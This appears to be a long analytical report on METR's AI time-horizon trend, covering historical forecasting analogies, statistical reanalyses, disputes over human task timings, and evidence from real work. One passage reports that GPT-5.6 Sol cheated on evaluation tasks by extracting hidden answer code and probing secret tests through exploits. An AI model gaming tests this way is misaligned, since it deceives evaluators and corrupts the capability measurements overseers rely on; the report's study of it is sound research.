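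Clock speed had been rising for two reasons, and a graph of clock speed showed only their combined effect. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues collected data on 790 processors and estimated that faster transistors alone would have brought clock speeds to only about 500 megahertz. Designers achieved most of the remaining increase by rearranging the circuits and splitting each instruction into more, shorter stages, from two in Intel's 80386 of the 1980s to over thirty in a later Pentium 4. Those designs used a lot of energy, and power per square millimetre of chip rose more than 32-fold by 2005.

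Engineers had kept power under control partly by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes two physical limits that ended this. Voltage was hard to reduce below one volt, and the insulating layer in each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip. Danowitz and colleagues found that transistor counts had grown 16,000-fold in the 25 years since the 80386, doubling every 21 or 22 months.

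Gelsinger showed that if all the existing trends continued, processors would soon need impractical amounts of power, and he proposed putting several processors on one chip. He still kept the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. This was more reasonable than it now seems, because clock speed had already levelled off once, in the mid-1980s, and then risen again when manufacturers switched to a different kind of transistor. A forecaster can know about an obstacle and still not know whether engineers will overcome it.

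Even in hindsight, people disagree about when the clock-speed trend ended. Danowitz and colleagues date the stagnation from 2000. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* treats a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 from 2004 as the high point, and Shape of Code gives 2007. These dates differ by seven years, as long as METR's whole series, even though manufacturers advertise clock speeds and the data cover decades.

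Whether the trend "continued" depended on which measure mattered to the user. A programmer waiting for an old program to run ten times faster needed an increase in clock speed that never came, but someone whose work could run on many processors at once could use the extra transistors. By 2001, clock speed and transistor count had risen together for years, so past data gave little reason to choose carefully between them.

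### Solar power and the forecasters who expected less

Solar power is the opposite case. Farmer and Lafond compared its trend with projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. The agency first assumed that solar panels would supply 11% of the world's electricity in 2050, and later raised this to 16% in a scenario favourable to renewable energy.

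The past trend pointed to something much faster. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy use grew by 2.6%, and solar's share had reached 0.22%. To find when that share would be 20%, Farmer and Lafond solved

$$0.0022 \times 1.425^{t} = 0.2 \times 1.026^{t}$$

which gives 13.7 years, or 2027. They offered this only as a point of comparison, without error bars, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

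The trend line implied that solar would supply about 8% of all energy by 2024, equivalent to roughly 20% of electricity. Solar actually supplied about 7% of electricity that year, which put it some three years behind the line. But that 7% was already nearly two-thirds of the IEA's original figure for 2050. The naive extrapolation was too high by a factor of three, but it still gave a better idea of what was coming than the IEA's figure did.

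The IEA's forecasters also made this mistake repeatedly. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra of the agency's yearly outlooks. According to Alexander, the forecasters saw a record amount of new solar power each year and expected the next year's additions to level off or even fall. They apparently changed their method little after each wrong forecast.

Other energy trends in Farmer and Lafond's paper turned out worse than expected, so official caution is not always a mistake. Someone who extended the growth of nuclear power in 1980 would have been far too optimistic. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

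Forecasters could have seen beforehand that solar power had more room to grow than clock speed. Solar supplied 0.2% of the world's energy, so it could double several times before demand ran short. Processors were already close to the limit on heat, as Gelsinger's own calculation showed. Counting the doublings left before the nearest known limit would have improved forecasts in both cases, but would not have made them perfect, since the earlier plateau in clock speed had also looked like a limit.

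### What carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond's error bars probably understate the uncertainty of a new trend like METR's, because of how the technologies were selected. A technology that was abandoned early never left ten years of prices and production figures. They also removed 13 technologies for lack of significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. They tested for improvement over each whole series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The trends that people remember are an even more selective sample. Moore's law is widely known because it lasted, and METR's graph became famous only after its line had stayed straight for years.

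Poor data also causes an error in the other direction. Many of the cost series are crude, and some compare products that changed a great deal, such as television sets. Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would make the forecasts more accurate. Neither study measures how much this error offsets the one from selecting successful technologies.

AI differs more sharply from most of these cases in its unit of measurement. A watt was the same in 2013 as in 1980, and anyone can read a price however low it falls. A time horizon, by contrast, is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks are used, and METR's change of tasks in January 2026 was enough to make its whole trend line steeper.

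Measurement errors also behave differently from the shocks in a random walk. If METR's tasks happen to suit one model, that advantage doesn't carry over to the next, whereas a real advance in training usually does. Starting a forecast from the latest value, as Farmer and Lafond do, makes sense for prices. But METR's latest value is somewhere between 5 and 66 hours, so starting from it would carry a large error into every later date. A line fitted through all the models is less affected by one bad measurement, but it reflects a real jump too slowly.

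METR's series is also short. It starts in 2019, which gives about six or seven yearly changes, compared with 33 for solar panels. Testing more models each year would not improve the slope estimate much. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values and the time between them, so dividing the same six years into 72 months does not change the formula's result. The problem is worst for the trend since 2024, which has only two yearly changes. The corrected variance six years ahead is then 34σ², and Farmer and Lafond could not test their method on fewer than four yearly changes.

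Nobody has a long enough record to measure σ well for time horizons, but older technologies give a rough idea of how large forecast errors could be in months. The cost of transistors fell quickly and fairly steadily, with yearly noise about half as large as the progress. For a trend that steady, a two-year forecast based on six past changes would have an error with a standard deviation of about 11 months' progress. For DNA sequencing, where the noise was about as large as the progress, it would be 23 months. As of February 2026, a horizon of one working month was two years away on the slowest of METR's three lines. AI may well be closer to DNA sequencing than to transistors, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were generally noisier.

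When they lengthened the history behind each test forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors kept shrinking, roughly as they would if each technology had a constant underlying rate. This suggests that a forecaster using METR's data should lean towards the 196-day doubling time since 2019 and be slow to adopt the 89-day one since 2024.

The best reason to hesitate is evidence, cited by Nagy and colleagues, that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They suspect that Moore's law is a good approximation only over short ones. If AI follows that pattern, including the older years will make the estimated growth rate too low. But two years of faster growth can't settle whether the pace has changed, so someone who prefers the 89-day line needs evidence from outside the graph.

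## What reanalyses of METR's data found

METR publishes its analysis code and its results for individual tasks, so outsiders can refit the graph under other assumptions. Refitting shows which parts of the graph depend on METR's choices, but it doesn't add harder tasks or timings from more people. Most of these refits lower the latest points, but none removes the steep rise since 2023.

### How high the latest points are

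In March 2026, Alexander Barry tested the fitting method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR. METR had just corrected the mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth. Its program penalised steep curves, a common technique called regularisation that stops a fit from following noise too closely. The penalty made every success curve slightly too flat. A strong system succeeds on most of the tasks it attempts, so flattening its curve moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty changed the horizons of older models less.

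Barry found that easy tasks can have a similar effect. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so each failure on one weighs heavily in the fit and flattens the curve. He counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

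He then tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He compared them by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the missing results. The version that predicted best gives every AI system's curve the same steepness, whereas METR fits a separate steepness for each system.

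The human times are a bigger problem, and the one Barry felt least sure about. By his estimate, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. A system that solves them gets credit for too many hours.

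To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to a dataset with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers only the newest points and makes the trend slightly less steep. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings of 141 days each. If Opus 4.6 really reached only 7 hours and 38 minutes, each doubling took 155 days. Growth since 2024 is still faster after the correction. Measured from GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes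 in May 2024, the doubling time goes from 88 days to 97.

Barry also removed the 34 publicly available tasks, in case AI companies had trained on them. Most 50% horizons moved up or down by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because of a few machine learning research tasks. It succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of work. Its horizon on the private tasks was 5 hours and 20 minutes with the noise correction added.

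All these values lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours but near the bottom, which is a reason to take the lower end more seriously than the upper. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

### When the tasks run out

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, stands by its core results. But in a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, he wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's error bars had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they were growing as the tasks became too easy for the best systems. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because AI systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

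Adding tasks helped only briefly. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30.

The shortage of hard tasks goes back to the test's original design. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is a critique by someone who had written tasks for the test. A co-author of METR's paper replied that a time horizon is easy to interpret but needs a lot of data. METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. This was enough for the models of early 2025, but it left few hard tasks for later models.

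Cheating makes the shortage worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

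| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top and bottom rows differ by 4.6 doublings, though both come from the same model attempting the same tasks. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of these tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

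METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its competitors. This was a reasonable way to judge the model's risks. But a forecaster can't use the model as fresh evidence for the trend, because METR had already used the trend to help judge the model's capabilities.

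### Equal multiples, unequal gains

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether human time is the right scale. Their reanalysis uses item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. Because a student's percentage score on an exam depends on how hard the questions were, item-response theory jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

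Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. If system *j* has ability α and task *i* has difficulty θ, its chance of success *p* follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i$$

where β is the same for every system. METR's method amounts to assuming that θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the shape instead. They used a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end, and required only that it never go down.

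The fuller model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and repeated attempts at the same task to have similar outcomes. A system's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running a system more times on the same tasks therefore adds much less information than the same number of independent runs would.

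The flat stretch of the two statisticians' curve, between 2 and 30 minutes, matters most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new estimates for these systems differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The new models also predicted held-out tasks better on all 12 measures the statisticians used, mostly because they made better predictions for systems in the middle of the range.

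None of this overturns the exponential pattern, and Nguyen and Fithian don't claim it does. Release dates play no part in their fit, so the fit itself can't produce a trend over time. When they plotted the ability scores directly, rescaled to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical, with an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so its graph effectively shows ability scores converted to minutes.

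This weakens the suspicion that growth since 2023 looks fast because AI systems were passing through a range where progress was easy. The ability scores rise in almost the same line, and the flat stretch doesn't inflate them. However, the labels are harder to take literally.

The labels become a practical problem again beyond 30 hours, where METR's older suite has no tasks. A working month is 2.5 doublings past that limit. Horizons could jump from days to months with little real progress if the curve is flat there, or seem to stall while AI systems kept improving if it is steep. The existing data give no reason to expect one over the other.

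### Whether the line is already bending

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a Wharton paper dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted the sigmoid that METR had dismissed to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which would mean the period of fastest growth was already over, but the next model exceeded their curve.

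Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. However, they had chosen the sigmoid to minimise this error, which measures horizons on an ordinary scale, while METR fits the logarithm. The longest horizons dominate on an ordinary scale, because missing a three-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 18 minutes, while predicting double the true value for a four-minute horizon is an error of only 4. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

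METR's values for models on either side of June 2025 were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The implied ceiling, twice the value at the inflection point, was therefore between three and four hours. METR had published a value of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's list of models doesn't include it. That measurement alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its interval went down to 1 hour and 49 minutes. The result for Opus 4.6, later in February, was clearly above the ceiling, since even the bottom of its interval is above five hours.

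The team's second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base language model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that OpenAI began training into its models with o1 in 2024. The first sigmoid levels off after November 2024 and the second after June 2026. Ge and colleagues also prove more generally that a product of sigmoids grows exponentially at first, slows each time one component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. A long exponential trend could therefore come from several technologies that each leveled off, as clock speeds partly did, and it would continue only as long as new ones kept arriving.

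In this second model, the reasoning component can at most double after June 2026 and the base component has little left to add, so the whole horizon could roughly double before stalling. That prediction is testable in principle. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week on the newer suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. The reported doubling time of about 3.6 months would make one and a half doublings since June, but METR has no reliable value for June on the old suite, so nobody can yet say how far the horizon has moved since then. The team presented both models to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as rigorous forecasts, and still called continued exponential growth plausible.

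Jonas Moss reached a more durable conclusion in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a post on LessWrong. He also used item-response theory, but he built the trend over time into the model and tried four shapes for it. Ability could rise in a straight line, which makes the time horizon exponential. It could follow a quadratic curve that steepens, a power law that can bend either way, or a curve that saturates. All four fitted the data through GPT-5.2 about equally well, and they predicted left-out results with nearly the same accuracy. Their forecasts for a 50% horizon were much further apart:

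| Growth in ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

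The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, which associates it with fully automated coding. The dates for one month are later than those from METR's own lines, probably because Moss counts a month as about 730 hours, around the clock, rather than 167 working hours, which adds 2.1 doublings. His doubling time for the straight line, 4.3 months, is almost the same as METR's.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed his initial assumption about that date, which means they contained almost no information about it. His power law allowed for a slowdown, but the fitted curve accelerated slightly.

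One of METR's contributors replied that Moss had ignored the models from 2019 to 2023, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, the differences in fit were even smaller, but the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. He prefers to leave the older models out, which is defensible but shortens an already short history.

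Measurements since then have only slightly narrowed the range of plausible curves. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview fits every curve that keeps rising. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, just below the 3.7 to 5.1 months that Moss gave for a steady exponential. This slightly favours the curves that steepen, but METR changed its tasks at the same time, and an earlier change in January had also steepened the line.

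Moss's other claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons tenfold, has held up less well. The claim depends on what 80% means. Suppose a system has a 98% chance of completing one hour-long task, an 80% chance on a second and a 20% chance on a third. Its success rate is 80% on the task of middle difficulty, but only 66% on a task picked at random. Moss thought METR was measuring the middle-task rate, and that the random-task rate was the one that mattered in practice. For the newest model in his comparison, apparently Opus 4.5, he estimated an 80% horizon of 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42.

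Two people who work with METR replied that its curve pools all tasks of a given length, so it comes closer to describing a randomly picked task. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed the method. One of the two, a statistician, had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model was treating errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Two careful analyses of much the same data therefore give 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, so a forecast based on the 80% horizon has a much less certain starting point than one based on the 50% horizon.

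### Who timed the tasks

Witkin disputes METR's human times, which all these refits accept. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional contacts. For the original graph, it used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task, and the same person often made several of these attempts. It paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but gave the bonus for speed only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin argues that most participants therefore earned more by working slowly. METR's own engineers, tested on problems from their own code, were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

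METR didn't comment for the article, but it has acknowledged elsewhere that its task times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. In its original paper, METR argued that even if the horizons were off by a factor of ten, AI would still be doing tasks that take people days or weeks within a decade. That argument holds if the error is the same for short and long tasks.

Witkin thinks the measured times overstate how long experts need by more on long tasks than on short ones. A very short task can't get much shorter, while an expert might finish a long one in a fraction of the measured time. In an extreme case, GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes is right, but Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours should be 72 minutes. The horizon then doubled only 4.2 times between the two models, once every 254 days instead of every 141. If that slower trend continued, AI would reach tasks that take an expert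 a month around the start of 2031.

Some of Witkin's own evidence, however, suggests faster growth. He cites METR's review of 50 recordings, in which people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25 to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the measured times of short tasks proportionally more than those of long ones. If half of GPT-4's four-minute time horizon was overhead, the doubling time since GPT-4 falls to 125 days. Nobody has timed enough experts on both short and long tasks to know which error is larger. METR's published intervals don't account for either error, because METR calculated them as if the human times were exact.

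Witkin also suspects that AI systems had seen some of the answers in training. Of the 35 task families he could trace, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Most horizons barely changed when Barry excluded the public tasks, which partly addresses this concern, but that test can't detect private tasks whose answers are online.

In December 2025, a critic on LessWrong raised the related concern that the original test had only 14 tasks in the range of about one to four hours, through which the best horizons had risen that year. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A company could also train on similar problems, because the tasks' topics were public and came largely from cybersecurity contests and machine learning. The critic also suspected that METR's logistic curve produced the straight trend almost automatically,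 because overall success rates were enough to reproduce it.

A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, showed that even a crude straight-line fit to each model's results gives an exponential trend, so the growth comes from the success rates rather than the choice of curve. But refitting those rates can't address the concern about targeted training, because a company that trained heavily on problems like METR's would produce the same success rates as one whose models had improved generally.

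### Level, slope and distance

Most corrections to METR's values shift the level of the trend. With a 131-day doubling time, correcting for noise moves the date when the time horizon reaches one working month from June to September 2027, and also removing the public tasks moves it to November. The treatment of cheating can shift the date by up to 20 months, but only if the forecast starts from GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

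Errors distort the trend's slope mainly when they grow or shrink with task length. Barry's noise correction addresses one such error and lengthens the doubling time by about 10%. This adds less than two months to the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working month, on top of the effect of the change in level. Witkin's objection could matter far more, but the size of its effect is unknown and the direction is uncertain.

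The shape of the curve matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Moss's straight line and quadratic give dates 10 months apart for a horizon of one month and 31 months apart for a horizon of 125 years. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch barely affects today's estimates, but another flat stretch beyond 30 hours could change the date for a working month, a much nearer milestone than 125 years.

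## Tests of the metric against other tasks and real work

All the refits used METR's own tasks. A forecast about jobs or research also assumes that AI systems are improving at other kinds of work. That assumption could be wrong if METR's tasks are unrepresentative, so that a system with a 12-hour horizon on them can only do much shorter tasks elsewhere. It could also be wrong if AI companies train their systems to do well on such tests, so that scores rise faster than ability.

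An unrepresentative test can still give the right growth rate, since the time horizon on real work may be ten times shorter but double just as often. But if companies train for the test, the measured growth rate is wrong too, and the forecast's error grows every year.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes to criticize the paper. A program scores each answer, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The AI system doesn't have to work or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to save a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The setting also mostly stays the same unless the system changes it. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

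METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" to see how it affects performance. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on both messier and tidier tasks. That suggests messiness lowers the level of the trend without changing its slope. However, the test covered only the tidier half of the scale. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

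AI research is the work that matters most for forecasts of rapid acceleration, and benchmarks of it have a similar weakness. In a post on measuring AI progress by expenditure, METR (2026) noted that most of these benchmarks have no human results for comparison, or only results after 8 or 40 hours of work. Their tasks also often differ from what researchers at the leading companies do.

### Other domains and other jobs

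METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, 2025) calculated time horizons from other benchmarks, often using estimates of how long the tasks take people. On science questions, competition mathematics and competition programming, the best systems had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks gave similar values.

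Horizons for visual computer use, where a system operates ordinary programs and websites by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at about the same rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, computer use lags by about two years. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, so a forecast for driving based on METR's slope would have been wrong by more every year.

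In ordinary office work, how long a task takes a person may not predict very well whether AI succeeds at it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Models from the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate was above 70%.

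The title contrasts a crashing wave, in which AI abruptly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks, with a rising tide, in which it improves gradually across many tasks at once. The team mostly found a rising tide. On METR's graph, a wave would roughly correspond to a steep success curve and a tide to a shallow one, where a task's length only weakly predicts whether a system will complete it.

A time horizon is hard to interpret when the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's logistic formula, *b* is the steepness of that fall, and the rise from 60% to 70% success on 90-minute tasks over 15 months is consistent with very different values of it. If *b* is 1, the 50% horizon grew from 2.3 to 3.5 hours, doubling about every two years. If *b* is 0.3, it grew from about 6 to 25 hours, doubling every seven months. Because the same two success rates fit both trends, a forecaster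 would do better to use the success rates themselves.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends persist, leading models will complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. The forecast does not predict a point at which a profession suddenly becomes automatable. It also applies only to work of "minimally sufficient quality", and an employer may want better.

### Developers who expected to be faster

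The best-known experiment on real work is now mainly of historical interest. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers who maintained large, mature software projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, averaging about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned whether the programmers could use AI tools on each task.

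The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, so most people would have expected them to be of some help with two-hour tasks.

This result doesn't directly contradict METR's graph, because a model that can complete a task that would take a new contractor an hour may still slow down someone who has known the code for years. But it shows that even an accurate time horizon is a poor guide to productivity, and that experienced users can badly misjudge how a model affects theirs.

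In a follow-up METR published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true speed-up was larger than measured and began to change the design of the experiment. The 19% slowdown from the first trial can't be treated as a fact about current systems, and the follow-up is too weak to replace it with another number.

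### When the score becomes the target

METR (2025) compared how people and programs judge the same work, to explain why AI did so well on hour-long tasks but did not help with real ones in the first trial. It gave an AI agent 18 tasks from real software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was ready to use. Even those that passed had problems such as poor documentation, too few tests or untidy code, which would have taken a person 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix.

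METR attributed the difference partly to how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to score a model's attempts. This works well for code that must pass a test, but less well for documentation, whose quality a program can't easily check. Because METR's own tasks also depend on automatic checks, AI systems may improve faster on them than on work that needs a human judge, even if no company is trying to do well on METR's graph.

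According to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. The LessWrong critic who pointed out that companies could train on problems like METR's also suspects, in *How to game the METR plot*, that Anthropic's models were weak on tasks of two to four hours because the company avoided training them on cybersecurity. If so, that choice of training subjects changed the models' measured horizon but not the length of task they could handle in general.

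No one has shown that a company trained its models specifically for METR's tasks. The broader effect of training on tasks that programs can check is harder to dismiss, and METR has warned about it in its own results. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, but it used an index of easily verified tasks and, Infobae reports, said this might exaggerate the real gain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates, up to a twelvefold increase in their own working speed. METR treated these as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up isn't the same as a company's.

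### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, addresses two of these criticisms by adding much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. The trend continues on the longer tasks, with the doubling time of about 3.6 months and the best results of around a working week that Faisal reported. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the added tasks are estimates, so the top of the new graph may depend on METR's judgement as well as on measured times.

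The results are weaker where no program can check the answer. In one test, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers, whose own job includes designing evaluations, found none of the designs useful. In another test, the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently pass METR's bar even if METR's staff would not use it.

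These ratings can't give a doubling time because they only rank the models. The gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be converted into hours, and nobody knows whether the next step up will take three months or three years. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did worse on open-ended ones, but thought much more work was needed.

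METR's exponential trend provides little evidence about how quickly AI is improving at choosing research directions, which is a serious gap for a forecast of automated AI research. Choosing a direction is hard to check automatically, and its results may take months to arrive.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also draw evidence from the work their employees give to AI systems every day. OpenAI first published monthly success rates from inside the company in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether each task had succeeded, and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The post also announced that OpenAI had reached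 its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days.

The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own, and the rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and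 43% for research infrastructure.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to challenge METR's graph. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, and it covers a single period. Naam then uses the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate the horizons that METR's test would show. His estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

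The 16 minutes is Naam's own adjusted value. He raised it above the figure OpenAI's data give directly because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. METR's tasks have clear instructions, so the comparison would be unfair to the agents without a correction like this.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. For the table, the typical task in each range is assumed to be at the range's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and METR's logistic curve is drawn through the two points.

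| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The result for October happens to match Naam's, although his includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. Both put the 80% horizon far below what METR's test would suggest.

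The last column shows that the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trends, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the curve became flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks. Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts concerns the 80% horizon between June and October, but the same agents improved quickly when measured by the 50% horizon.

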